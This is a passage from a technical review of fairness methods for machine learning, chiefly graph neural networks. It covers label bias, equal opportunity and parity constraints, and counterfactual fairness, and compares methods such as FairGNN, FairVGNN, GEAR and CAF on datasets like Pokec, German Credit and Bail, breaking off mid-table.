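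In a hypothetical example, a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. Half of each group has a strong credit history and half has a weak one. In both groups, 80% of applicants with strong histories and 20% of those with weak ones are good risks. The most accurate rule is to accept only applicants with strong histories, which is right 80% of the time. But the bank's records wrongly list half of group B's good risks, chosen at random, as bad.

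| Good risks | Group A | Group B, in truth | Group B, in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong history | 320 of 400 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Weak history | 80 of 400 | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Most people in group B are recorded as bad risks, even among those with strong histories, so an unconstrained learner rejects the whole group.

| Rule | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels | Recorded true positive rate, A and B |
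|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong histories in A, nobody in B | 79% | 74% | 80% and 0% |
| Accept strong histories in both | 77% | 80% | 80% and 80% |
| Reject everyone | 55% | 50% | 0% and 0% |
| Accept everyone | 45% | 50% | 100% and 100% |

An equal opportunity constraint excludes the first rule. The second has the highest recorded accuracy of the remaining rules, so the learner chooses it. This lowers recorded accuracy by two points but raises true accuracy by six.

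The constraint works because random mislabelling does not change the true positive rate. It removes half of group B's recorded positives among the accepted and half among the rejected, so the best rule accepts 40 of 50 instead of 80 of 100, which is still 80%. The learner can no longer reject all of group B without also rejecting all of group A, whose records are sound. Blum and Stangl prove that the only serious rivals to the best rule are rejecting everyone and accepting everyone. With mislabelling alone, the best rule beats rejecting everyone if

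$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big((1-\eta)(1-2\nu) - \eta\big) > 0$$

The first term comes from group A and the second from group B. In the example, they add up to 0.44. If group B made up 80% of the applicants instead of 20%, the total would be −0.04, and the learner would reject everyone. A similar condition rules out accepting everyone. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and $\eta$ is below one third, both conditions hold for any degree of under-sampling and any rate of mislabelling below 100%.

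Other constraints are less reliable. Equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, excludes the best rule in the example. That rule accepts 20% of the recorded bad risks in group A but 40% of those in group B, because many of the people recorded as bad risks in group B are actually good risks.

Demographic parity fails when the records leave people out. Suppose that labels are perfectly predictable, half of each group are good risks, and half of group B's good risks are missing from the data. The data then contain 50 good risks and 100 bad risks from group B. A perfect classifier accepts a third of group B and half of group A, which violates parity on the training data. To restore parity with the fewest errors, the learner also accepts 25 of group B's bad risks. Without the constraint, it would have found the perfect classifier. In the full population, the parity-constrained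 classifier accepts 62.5% of group B and 50% of group A, so it violates parity there.

Blum and Stangl describe demographic parity as inadequate for mislabelling too, but the loan example does not support this. Accepting applicants with strong histories means accepting half of each group regardless of the labels, so a parity constraint leads to the same rule as equal opportunity. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) prove that if the errors are mislabelled positives in the disadvantaged group, rules trained to satisfy either demographic parity or equal opportunity still satisfy that constraint on the true labels, while rules trained for equal false positive rates do not.

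Blum and Stangl also consider reweighting, which gives group B's recorded positives more weight until they make up the same share as in group A. This corrects either under-sampling or mislabelling on its own, but can fail when both occur. If the records mislabel some positives and omit some negatives, the recorded base rate can still be correct, so reweighting changes nothing.

### How far the result extends

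The assumption that every person's label is equally unpredictable is strong. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) let $\eta$ vary from person to person below an upper bound, and show that the same conditions are sufficient when the bound replaces $\eta$. They also prove that the conditions are necessary in Blum and Stangl's original setting.

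A second result covers arbitrary data but lets the classifier abstain, at a penalty, on people whose chance of a positive label is near 50%. If the best abstaining classifier treats the groups equally among the people it does decide, an equal opportunity constraint on the corrupted data recovers all of those decisions. A third result covers restricted families of classifiers, which are closer to a neural network of a fixed design. It requires that the best classifier in the family already satisfies equal opportunity and remains the best when everyone's chances of a positive label shift slightly. If it remains the best under shifts of about 5%, group B is a fifth of the population and nobody is missing from the data, the result holds when up to 25% of group B's positives are mislabelled, much less than the 50% in the loan example.

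Equal opportunity also eventually stops recovering the best classifier if the same corruption recurs in every round of data collection and removes some of group B's negatives. Sharma and Deshpande state conditions under which demographic parity also recovers the best classifier, but Blum and Stangl's counterexample satisfies the inequalities in those conditions, so the theorem should be treated with caution.

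None of these proofs involves a graph. The argument about mislabelling should carry over to a graph network flexible enough to represent the best rule, because mislabelling leaves every person and link in place. The argument about under-sampling is harder to extend, because removing people from a network also removes their links and changes their neighbours' representations.

### Experiments with two sets of labels

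Testing the argument on real people requires biased labels for training and better ones for evaluation. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, built such a dataset from existing records of students' free time, study habits and exam results. They asked participants to predict the students' grades from limited information, expecting bias against boys because of stereotypes that boys are lazier and less mature. The predictions did show this bias. They treat the predictions as the biased labels and the exam results as the fair ones.

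*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used this dataset of 856 students to benchmark ten fairness methods. Four change the training data, five change the training itself, and one sets a separate threshold for each group after training. Defrance and colleagues trained neural networks on the participants' predictions at a range of fairness settings, with five random splits of the data. They tested each network against both the participants' predictions and the exam results.

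As fairness increased, accuracy measured against the participants' predictions fell, as usual, but accuracy measured against the exam results rose. The ranking of the methods also changed, and those with the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the less biased ones. This makes sense because the method that loses the least accuracy on biased labels is likely to be one that reproduces more of their bias.

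The result is the best direct evidence for the biased-label view, but it comes from one small dataset, and the direction of the bias was known. Participants underrated boys, and a fairness constraint raises the predictions for boys. The exam results may not be neutral either, as Defrance and colleagues call them only less biased. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) use a version of the same student data in which boys pass 5.7 points less often than girls, and suggest that this gap may be a historical bias.

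Legast and colleagues also ran a larger test, with 7,040 Open University students on a science and technology course. Men and women passed at nearly the same rate, so the researchers assumed the original labels were fair. They then deliberately mislabeled men by lowering the men's scores by increasing amounts before applying the pass mark. They trained random forests (a standard non-graph classifier) with eight fairness methods and evaluated each on both the original and the corrupted labels.

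Two methods flip a model's least confident predictions in the disadvantaged group's favour, one aiming for statistical parity and the other for equal opportunity. They did best on the fair labels but looked poor on the biased ones. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the training data looked good on the biased labels but lost much accuracy on the fair ones.

The ranking of the methods changed when the data were corrupted in a different way. Legast and colleagues removed men who had passed and women who had failed, and left the remaining labels unchanged. Flipping predictions to improve statistical parity now introduced a bias against women, while deleting the sensitive attribute improved both fairness and accuracy. A researcher who does not know how the data were corrupted therefore cannot tell which method to use. The experiment also did not include methods that build fairness into training,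 as most graph methods do.

### Two explanations for the same records

In the loan example, the bank's records list 40% of group B's strong histories and 10% of its weak ones as good risks. The records would be the same if the labels were correct and members of group B really did repay less often. Accuracy on recorded labels would then be true accuracy, and equal opportunity would lower it from 79% to 77%. The records are therefore consistent with fairness raising true accuracy by six points if the labels are biased, or lowering it by two if they are correct.

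Blum and Stangl can estimate the rate of mislabelling by comparing the share of positives in the two groups, but only because they assume equal base rates. They acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic in some settings. Where they consider it justified, the evidence comes from outside the training data, as with alleged crimes that two groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. More records of the same kind do not help. Liao and Naghizadeh point out that a lender who rejects a qualified applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid.

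The pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. Lenders argues that real discrimination also depends on a person's other characteristics, so flipping labels at random within a group imitates it poorly. Suppose the 50 mislabelled good risks in group B all had strong histories. The records would show 30 good risks with strong histories and 20 with weak ones, and the best rule would have a recorded true positive rate of 60% in group B, against 80% in group A. An equal opportunity constraint would exclude the best rule, although the number of errors is unchanged.

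The plausibility of label errors also depends on what the label records. The labels in Credit Defaulter and NBA record missed payments and salaries, which a prejudiced observer could not easily get wrong. Discrimination may have lowered a player's salary, but a model that predicts salaries accurately has to reproduce that effect, and a "fair" label would require a guess at what the player should have earned. The argument that labels are biased is stronger when the label is someone's decision, such as a banker's refusal to lend.

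No graph dataset with both biased and corrected labels appears to exist, so nobody has yet repeated the school experiment on a graph network. The closest is a synthetic graph in *MAPPING* (Song and Palanisamy, 2024), which has 2,500 nodes in groups of 500 and 2,000. It has biased and debiased versions of the features and links, but not of the labels. Researchers could build a graph from the 856 students in the school experiment by linking those with similar records, as Agarwal and colleagues did with German Credit. But those links would only reflect similarity, so the experiment would not show how label bias behaves in a network of real friendships such as Pokec.

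## The view that the loss comes from how the network is trained

A fairness method can lower accuracy even when the labels are correct and both groups have the same base rate. Most fairness methods for graph networks try to remove group membership from the representations, but features that reveal a person's group often help to predict the label too. If training discards the information about the label along with the information about the group, the network makes mistakes that neither Zhao and Gordon's bound nor biased labels can explain. A better training method could avoid these mistakes.

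### Deleting a direction or subtracting a shift

Suppose each person belongs to group A or group B and has two features, which place them at a point on a plane. Half of each group has a positive label. A positive label moves a person's point one unit to the right, and a negative label moves it one unit to the left. Belonging to group A also moves the point some distance up and to the right at 45 degrees, and belonging to group B moves it the same distance in the opposite direction. Random noise with a standard deviation of one unit then scatters the points in every direction. Within each group, the class means are therefore 2 standard deviations apart.

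One way to remove group information is to subtract each group's average position from its members' points. Half of each group is positive, so the class shifts cancel in the average and only the group shift is subtracted. The two groups then have identical distributions. A classifier that accepts every point to the right of the centre errs only when noise moves a point more than one standard deviation the wrong way, so its accuracy is $\Phi(1)$ = 84.1%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. No classifier could do better even if there were no group shift.

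The other way is to keep only each point's position along the line perpendicular to the diagonal. This also removes all group information, because the group shift has no component along that line. But the class shift has a component of only sin 45° = 0.71 units there, while the noise is unchanged, so accuracy falls to $\Phi(0.71)$ = 76.0%.

The loss depends on the angle $\theta$ between the class direction and the group direction, since deletion leaves an accuracy of $\Phi(\sin\theta)$.

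| Angle between class and group directions | Accuracy after subtracting group averages | Accuracy after deleting the group direction |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 60° | 84.1% | 80.7% |
| 45° | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| 30° | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 0° | 84.1% | 50.0% |

Subtraction requires knowing each person's group when the model makes a prediction. Without that information, a network has to infer the group from the features and links, which it cannot do reliably if the group shift is small compared with the noise.

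### Adversaries and masked features

FairGNN, the method of Dai and Wang, trains an adversary to predict the sensitive attribute from each node's representation, and trains the graph network to classify nodes while making the adversary fail. Few people disclose the attribute, so a separate graph network estimates it for everyone else. On Pokec-z, this estimator reached an AUC of 80% after training on only 200 people whose attribute was known. Because adversarial training is unstable, the training objective also penalises any correlation between the predicted labels and the estimated groups. Dai and Wang prove that if the adversary can do no better than chance, the representations have the same distribution in both groups and the predictions satisfy statistical parity. The proof assumes that the estimates are better than random and that their errors are unrelated to the representations.

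The adversary's loss treats a feature that reveals only the group the same as one that also predicts the label. In the two-feature example, deletion and subtraction both leave the adversary guessing the group. Subtraction gives a lower classification loss, but the network can learn it only if it can infer the group and training goes well.

That may explain why FairGNN's results differ between datasets. In Dai and Wang's experiments, the parity gap on Pokec-z fell from 9.9 points to 0.9, while accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 70.0%. On NBA, the gap fell from 7.9 to 1.0 and accuracy from 71.2% to 71.1%. But *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that on German Credit, FairGNN lowered AUC from 74.1 to 67.4 as it cut the parity gap from 35.2 points to 3.5. The network can easily infer a person's region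 from the links in Pokec, but gender is harder to infer in German Credit, which has only 1,000 people. The results also depend on the settings. Dai and Wang found that accuracy on Pokec-z fell rapidly when the fairness terms had too much weight, and that too strong an adversary widened the parity gap again.

Masking deletes information more directly, by setting some input features to zero for every node. Wang and colleagues tested a simple version before building their own method, FairVGNN. They ranked the features by their correlation with the sensitive attribute, once in the original data and once after message passing. Each time, they removed the top four features and trained a GCN on the rest.

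| Features removed | AUC, German Credit | Parity gap, German Credit | AUC, Credit Defaulter | Parity gap, Credit Defaulter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 74.1 | 35.2 | 73.9 | 12.9 |
| top four in the original data | 73.8 | 11.4 | 72.9 | 12.0 |
| top four after message passing | 72.8 | 8.3 | 72.9 | 12.0 |

In message passing, the network averages over neighbours, so a feature that has little to do with gender in a person's own record can become correlated with it. On German Credit, masking features closed most of the gap and lowered AUC by about one point. On Credit Defaulter, masking lowered AUC by as much but hardly changed the gap, so the deleted features were useful for prediction and the remaining nine still carried the group information.

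FairVGNN learns which features to mask. It gives each feature a probability of being kept, draws ten random masks, and adjusts the probabilities so that an adversary cannot predict the group from the resulting representations. A penalty on masking discourages the network from discarding features that only help with the task. FairVGNN also limits the network's first-layer weights, most tightly for the features it masks most often.

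On Credit Defaulter, masks and weight limits each made the network fairer but lowered its AUC. With neither, AUC was 73.1 and the parity gap was 11.9 points. The corresponding figures were 72.5 and 6.9 with weight limits alone, 71.8 and 9.1 with masks alone, and 71.3 and 5.0 with both, although the gaps varied by several points between runs. But accuracy rose from 76.4% with neither to 78.0% with both. Wang and colleagues say such losses in AUC occur because fairness constraints "also remove some task-related information". On Bail, however, FairVGNN with GraphSAGE, another standard graph network, raised AUC from 90.7 to 91.6 and halved the parity gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that random masking also acts as data augmentation, which helps a network generalise.

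### Dropped edges, and how links carry the group

Averaging over neighbours can make groups easier to tell apart even though it brings their averages closer together. Suppose each person's new feature is the average over nine people, including that person, and eight of the nine are in that person's group. The difference between the group averages shrinks to 8/9 − 1/9 = 7/9 of its former size. But averaging nine independent values reduces the random spread to a third, so the groups are 2.3 times as far apart as before, measured in standard deviations. If only five of the nine are in the person's group, the factor is 0.33, and the groups overlap more than before.

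Wang and colleagues derive the first part of this in general. If a share $\chi$ of the people in each average belongs to the person's own group, one round of averaging multiplies the difference between the group means by $2\chi - 1$, which is zero when the mixture is even. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result in *Equipping Federated Graph Neural Networks with Structure-Aware Group Fairness*. The correlation between the representations and the group grows with the difference between the share of links within groups and the share between them, and disappears when the shares are equal. Both results assume normally distributed features and a network without nonlinear steps. Almost all links in Pokec-z are within groups, so the difference between the two shares is nearly as large as it can be.

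*FairDrop* (2021) addresses the imbalance by randomly removing links during training, with a higher chance of removing links within a group. A parameter controls how strongly it favours removing those links, and at its lowest setting all links are equally likely to be removed.

The drawback is that the same links carry information about the label. If seven of the nine people in an average share a person's class, averaging moves the classes 1.7 times as far apart, relative to their spread. With only three people in the same proportions, the factor is just under 1, so the links no longer help. In Pokec-z, Dai and Wang count 842,961 links within groups and 39,804 between them. Balancing the two by removal alone would delete 91% of all links, leaving about 1.2 per person instead of 13. In NBA it would delete 47%. Removing fewer links leaves more of the imbalance.

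*Unbiased GNN Learning via Fairness-Aware Subgraph Diffusion* (Alchihabi and Guo, 2025) compared FairDrop with GCA, a training method with no fairness component. On Pokec-z, FairDrop was less accurate (67.8% against 69.3%), and its parity gap was only 0.3 points smaller. On Pokec-n, it was slightly more accurate than GCA, and its parity gap was about half as large. These comparisons are between complete methods, so the differences may not come from the dropped links alone.

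Removing links also cannot help a person whose neighbours all belong to one group. *FairSample* therefore adds links between people in different groups who have similar features, and uses reinforcement learning to choose which neighbours to average. Compared with ordinary graph networks, it improved fairness by up to 65.5% and lowered accuracy by at most 5.0%.

### Neutralising instead of filtering

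*FairSIN* (2024) argues that filtering out sensitive information risks losing other information too. Its method instead adds information that cancels the group signal. It gives more weight to each node's neighbours from the other group before it applies an adversary.

In the two-feature example, averaging each person's features with those of one neighbour from the other group cancels the two group shifts exactly and reduces the noise to 0.71 of its former size. Accuracy then depends on how often the neighbour has the same label as the person. If neighbours always do, accuracy is 92.1%, higher than with subtraction, because the neighbour adds evidence. If three quarters do, it is 81.6%. If the neighbour's label is unrelated to the person's, it is 71.1%, worse than deleting the group direction. Neutralising is therefore better than filtering only if links between groups tend to join people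 with the same label.

Such links can also be scarce. Pokec-z has 39,804 of them for 67,797 people, so many people probably have no friend in the other group.

In *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2023) build the cancellation into every layer. Each node adds the representations of nodes in the other group and subtracts those of its own group, with larger weights for more similar nodes. They prove an upper bound on the parity gap that falls as the groups' average representations converge. But the bound has a second term that does not shrink when the groups converge, because it depends on how far individual features lie from the overall average. The theorem therefore supports the design but does not guarantee a small gap.

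*Causality-Inspired Disentanglement for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares *FairSIN* with plain GraphSAGE. On Bail, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 88.4% with *FairSIN*, and the parity gap fell from 8.1 points to 1.3. On German Credit, neutralising with *FairSIN* reduced the gap from 14.3 points to 1.6, but accuracy also fell, from 71.6% to 69.5%.

### Recent methods that report little or no loss

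Alchihabi and Guo's own method removes bias from the graph before training a classifier on it. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise that has been added to data. The method first cuts the graph into small subgraphs and trains a network to predict the sensitive attribute from them. It then adds random noise to the subgraphs, along with changes that make the attribute easier to predict, and trains two more networks to estimate everything that was added. Finally, it applies these two networks to the original subgraphs for a few steps, removing the bias they have learned to estimate, and trains an ordinary graph neural network on the result.

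Alchihabi and Guo report "only a minimal decrease in accuracy". Their method had a parity gap of 0.8 points at 66.3% accuracy on Pokec-n, and 0.9 points at 69.2% on NBA. Leaving out the diffusion step lowered accuracy on these datasets by 1.3 and 1.7 points, though that version's results varied by about as much between runs. But on Pokec-z, the diffusion step lowered accuracy from 67.7% to 66.2%. Graphair, an earlier method that learns an altered version of the graph, had higher accuracy there (68.2%) and a slightly smaller parity gap, but a larger equal opportunity gap. Alchihabi and Guo did not compare their method with an ordinary graph network, so their results do not show how much fairness lowered accuracy.

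FairSNR, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency*, tries to keep only the information that determines the label. A representation $c$ is sufficient if it leads to the right label $y$, and necessary if changing it to some other $\bar{c}$ would change the label. Under assumptions that rule out hidden common causes and effects in opposite directions, both properties can be combined in one score:

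$$\mathrm{PNS} = P(Y=y \mid C=c) - P(Y=y \mid C=\bar{c})$$

One part of the network produces the altered representations that are hardest for the classifier. The classifier has to predict the correct label from the original representation and a different label from the altered one. An adversary also removes group information.

Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial training on mixed representations discards useful factors. Their method, CDFG, creates a second version of the graph in which each person has a random sensitive attribute and links to people with similar features. It then trains the network so that each dimension of a representation agrees across the two versions and is uncorrelated with the other dimensions. A learned mask selects half of the dimensions for predicting the label and leaves the other half for predicting the group.

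The table compares both methods with the ordinary network that each builds on, a GCN for FairSNR and GraphSAGE for CDFG.

| Method | Dataset | Measure | Ordinary network | Fair method | Parity gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairSNR | Pokec-n | AUC | 74.9 | 77.3 | 7.2 and 1.1 |
| FairSNR | Pokec-z | AUC | 75.4 | 76.2 | 7.0 and 0.9 |
| FairSNR | German Credit | AUC | 73.5 | 66.2 | 33.8 and 0.6 |
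| FairSNR | Credit Defaulter | AUC | 73.8 | 68.3 | 12.5 and 1.7 |
| CDFG | Bail | accuracy | 87.4% | 89.2% | 8.1 and 0.5 |
| CDFG | German Credit | accuracy | 71.6% | 69.8% | 14.3 and 0.4 |
| CDFG | Credit Defaulter | accuracy | 74.2% | 77.7% | 16.4 and 0.4 |

FairSNR improved both AUC and fairness on the two Pokec graphs but lost 7.3 and 5.5 points of AUC on the two credit graphs. Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to a trade-off on small datasets, where features linked to the sensitive attribute may also be strongly linked to the label. That is plausible for German Credit but less so for Credit Defaulter, which has 30,000 people.

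CDFG's best result is on Bail, where F1 also rose, from 81.6% to 85.6%. The gain in accuracy is about as large as the variation between runs. The paper's ablation table lists 81.6% as the accuracy of the same model, probably a copying error, since an F1 score in that table has the same value. The gain on Credit Defaulter is less convincing. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, 77.9% of people in that dataset and 70.0% in German Credit have a positive label. A model that accepts everyone would have those accuracies and no fairness gap, and CDFG's accuracy is within 0.2 points of them on both datasets. Accepting everyone would also match FairSNR's F1 of 82.4% on German Credit.

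### What a better method cannot recover

No training method can avoid an accuracy loss that follows from the fairness requirement itself. In the two-feature example this loss was zero because the base rates were equal. Suppose instead that 70% of group A and 50% of group B are positive, with groups of equal size and everything else unchanged. The best classifier that knows the group is then 85.1% accurate without a fairness constraint and 82.4% accurate when acceptance rates must be exactly equal. A method that deletes the group direction loses more than these 2.7 points. A better method can recover the excess, but no method can recover the 2.7 points under the same requirement.

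The gains in the table do not contradict this, because the ordinary networks were well below the best possible accuracy. On Bail, the base rates differ by 7.5 points, so with CDFG's parity gap of 0.5 points, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 7 points. CDFG's overall error rate is 10.8%, which puts the sum at about 22 points, so there is still room to improve the classifier and make it fair at the same time.

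A fair method that beats an ordinary network may therefore have improved the classifier by more than its fairness component lowered accuracy. Choosing a different ordinary network can change accuracy more than any of these methods. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Bail, replacing a GCN with GraphSAGE raised accuracy by 5 points, while adding CDFG to GraphSAGE raised it by 1.7. Measuring how much fairness lowers accuracy would require training the same method with and without its fairness component and tuning both versions equally well.

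Liu and colleagues' ablation comes close to such a test. When they kept the adversary but removed the requirement that representations be necessary and sufficient, predictive performance dropped noticeably. This suggests that the adversary discards useful information unless the requirement preserves it.

The losses in AUC are the clearest sign that training matters. Separate thresholds for each group can close the parity gap without changing AUC, so equal acceptance rates alone cannot explain FairSNR's loss of 7.3 points on German Credit. The loss comes from the stricter aim of learning representations that hide group membership, or from how the network was trained to do this.

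## What counterfactual fairness demands of a graph network, and what it costs

A model can accept two groups at equal rates and still treat some of their members differently because of their group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the criterion of that name to rule this out. Checking it requires comparing a person with the same person in the other group, which nobody can observe.

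Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, show how to construct one from a causal model, a set of equations for how some variables determine others. Suppose a tax office predicts fraud from income $I$, and nationality $N$ (1 for locals, 0 for immigrants) affects income:

$$I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U$$

where $U$ is everything else about the person that affects income. A local with an income of 0.9 has a $U$ of 0.2. As an immigrant, the same person would keep that $U$ and have an income of 0.7. The model is fair to this person if it makes the same prediction at 0.7 as at 0.9. Changing only the nationality entry and leaving the income at 0.9 would be a much weaker test, and a model that ignores nationality would always pass it.

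In a network there is more to change. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, point out that a loan applicant's race can influence where they live and whom they know, so their features and their links might both have been different. The race of the applicant's contacts also matters, because message passing mixes the contacts' features into the applicant's representation. Ma and colleagues therefore require that each person's representation stay the same whatever attribute values everyone in the network had:

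$$P\big((Z_i)_{S \leftarrow s'} \mid X, A\big) = P\big((Z_i)_{S \leftarrow s''} \mid X, A\big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the representation of person $i$, $X$ and $A$ are the observed features and links, and $s'$ and $s''$ are any two assignments of the attribute to all the people. A network of $n$ people has $2^n$ such assignments.

The counterfactual can be ambiguous even for one person. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask what it would mean for a Black defendant to have been White. He might have been born to White parents, or his parents might have been born to White parents. He might have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood or in a different one. His friends would be different in each case.

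### Flipping, generating and searching

*Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (Wo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to build the comparison case. A method can flip the attribute and leave everything else unchanged, generate a new version of the graph, or search the data for a similar person in the other group.

NIFTY, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, pulls each person's representation towards those of altered copies, including one with the attribute flipped and others with random noise in the features or a few missing links. It also divides the weights that each layer applies to a person's own representation by their largest singular value, which is the most they can stretch any input. Agarwal and colleagues prove that flipping the attribute then changes a person's representation by no more than it changes the input. But the proof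 treats the neighbours' representations as fixed, which is exact only in the first layer. In later layers, the neighbours' representations can change too, because each neighbour averages over the person whose attribute was flipped.

Across five types of network and three datasets, NIFTY cut the share of predictions that change after a flip by an average of 92%. AUC fell in 12 of the 15 comparisons, although Agarwal and colleagues report no sacrifice in predictive performance. On Bail, the AUC of a GCN fell from 86.5 to 81.4, and most of that drop seems to come from the limit on the weights. With the similarity loss alone, AUC was 84.8 and 1.6% of predictions changed after a flip. With the weight limit alone, AUC was 80.0 and 2.6% changed.

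GEAR, the method of Ma and colleagues, generates a new graph around each person. It keeps the 20 people who matter most to that person, according to a score based on the links, and compresses this small graph into a list of numbers for each member. An adversary predicts from these numbers how many of the 20 belong to each group, and training makes its predictions fail. A decoder learns to rebuild the small graph's features and links from the compressed numbers and the attribute values. After training the decoder, GEAR changes the attribute of the central person, or of randomly chosen neighbours, and decodes again to get the features and links the people in it might have had. It then trains the classifier with a penalty on the distance between each person's representations in the original and generated graphs.

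Nobody knows the true counterfactuals for real people, so Ma and colleagues had to simulate them for the evaluation too. For Bail and Credit Defaulter, they shifted each person's features by the difference between the two groups' averages and redrew the links according to similarity. They then counted the predictions that changed when they assigned the attribute to none, half or all of the people. They also built a synthetic network of 2,000 people with a known causal model. The NIFTY and GraphSAGE rows below use the same type of network.

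| Dataset | Method | AUC | Predictions that change | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | GraphSAGE | 78.9 | 17.2% | 5.3 |
| Synthetic | FairGNN | 73.5 | 67.8% | 4.2 |
| Synthetic | NIFTY | 75.5 | 14.7% | 4.8 |
| Synthetic | GEAR | 79.3 | 0.2% | 6.4 |
| Bail | GraphSAGE | 90.5 | 8.8% | 8.6 |
| Bail | FairGNN | 88.2 | 4.2% | 7.4 |
| Bail | NIFTY | 87.6 | 1.3% | 4.7 |
| Bail | GEAR | 89.6 | 0.3% | 5.8 |
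| Credit Defaulter | GraphSAGE | 75.6 | 6.2% | 10.9 |
| Credit Defaulter | FairGNN | 68.0 | 10.5% | 18.7 |
| Credit Defaulter | NIFTY | 73.0 | 0.4% | 9.4 |
| Credit Defaulter | GEAR | 74.0 | 0.1% | 10.4 |

On the synthetic network, where the attribute affects features and links, NIFTY did little better than plain GraphSAGE, while GEAR removed nearly all the changes in predictions caused by changing the attribute. On the two real datasets, flipping the attribute worked almost as well as generating counterfactuals. FairGNN, which trains for equal treatment of groups, had the smallest parity gap on the synthetic network, but two thirds of its predictions changed with the attribute.

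Wo and colleagues object that generated people are still unrealistic, so their method, Fair-ICD, searches for real ones. It replaces each neighbour from a person's own group with the most similar person from the other group. In Pokec-n, this reduced the number of people with no neighbour in the other group from 46,134 to 8,183, out of 66,569. Combined with an adversary, Fair-ICD cut a GCN's parity gap from 3.8 points to 0.7, and accuracy went from 68.6% to 69.1%, which is within the variation between runs. On the same data, NIFTY cut the gap to 1.2 points and lowered accuracy to 67.2%.

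### How CAF works

*Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAF, which also searches for similar people but uses their labels as well as their features. Later methods extend CAF with supervised contrastive losses. CAF's causal model has five variables. The sensitive attribute determines hidden environment features, such as the physical traits that differ between men and women. Separately, hidden content features determine the label. Both sets of features shape what the network observes, which is the person's own record and links.

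In this model the attribute and the label are independent, so the two groups have equal base rates. The attribute and the label become related only conditional on the observed data. Suppose half of each group has a positive label, and the only recorded feature is a total, with one point for a positive label and one point for belonging to group A. Someone with a total of 1 is either a negative member of A or a positive member of B. A network that accepts everyone with at least 1 point accepts all of group A and half of group B, so its parity gap is 50 points and its accuracy is 75%. If another feature reveals the group, the network can subtract group A's point and classify everyone correctly, with no parity gap.

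CAF tries to learn this separation. It splits each person's representation $h_i$ into a content part $c_i$ and an environment part $e_i$ of equal length, and the classifier uses only the content part. The prediction loss is the usual one, computed on the set $V_L$ of people with known labels:

$$L_{pred} = \frac{1}{|V_L|} \sum_{i \in V_L} \ell(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy between the predicted label $\hat{y}_i$ and the true one. This loss alone would let group information into the content part.

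To keep it out, CAF looks for two kinds of match for every person. The ten nearest people with the same label and the other attribute should have the same content part. The ten nearest people with the other label and the same attribute should have the same environment part. For B3 in the loan example, a good risk in group B, CAF would look for the first kind among A1 to A4 and for the second among B4 and B5. Nearness is the distance between whole representations, and CAF repeats the search every ten rounds of training. The invariance loss is

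$$L_{inv} = \frac{1}{|V| K} \sum_{i \in V} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ d(c_i, c_{ik}) + d(e_i, e_{ik}) + \gamma K\, |\cos(c_i, e_i)| \Big]$$

where $V$ is the set of all people, $K$ is 10, $c_{ik}$ is the content part of person $i$'s $k$-th match from the other group, $e_{ik}$ is the environment part of the $k$-th match with the other label, and $d$ is a distance. The last term, with weight $\gamma$, pushes the content and environment parts of the same person to be perpendicular, so that they hold different information.

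Most people in the training graph have no known label, so CAF first trains an ordinary network and uses its predictions as pseudo-labels. These can carry the first network's bias into the search. For example, the loan model wrongly rejects B3, who is a good risk. If B3's true label were unknown, the pseudo-label would be "bad risk", and the only match in group A would be A5, who really is a bad risk. CAF would then pull B3's content part towards A5's, even though their true labels differ.

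The sufficiency loss makes the two parts together retain enough information to predict who links to whom:

$$L_{suf} = -\frac{1}{|E| + |E^-|} \sum_{(i,j) \in E \cup E^-} \Big[ a_{ij} \log p_{ij} + (1 - a_{ij}) \log(1 - p_{ij}) \Big]$$

where $E$ is the set of real links, $E^-$ is a sample of pairs without one, $a_{ij}$ is 1 for a real link and 0 otherwise, and $p_{ij}$ is the link probability that CAF computes from $h_i$ and $h_j$. (The published formula has $\log p_{ij}$ in both terms, evidently a misprint.) The total loss is

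$$L = L_{pred} + \alpha L_{inv} + \beta L_{suf}$$

with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that the researcher sets.

CAF's search for counterfactuals assumes that a person's label would have been the same in the other group. That assumption would fail at a bank that lends less to women, because a rejected woman's true counterfactual might be a man who got the loan, but CAF would match her with a rejected man.

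### What CAF gained and lost

Guo and colleagues compared CAF with plain GraphSAGE, the network it builds on, on three real datasets. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Measure | GraphSAGE | CAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | AUC | 74.5 | 71.9 |
| German Credit | F1 | 81.2 | 82.2 |
| German Credit | Parity gap | 23.8 | 6.6 |
| German Credit | Equal opportunity gap | 15.1 | 1.6 |
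| Bail | AUC | 90.5 | 91.4 |
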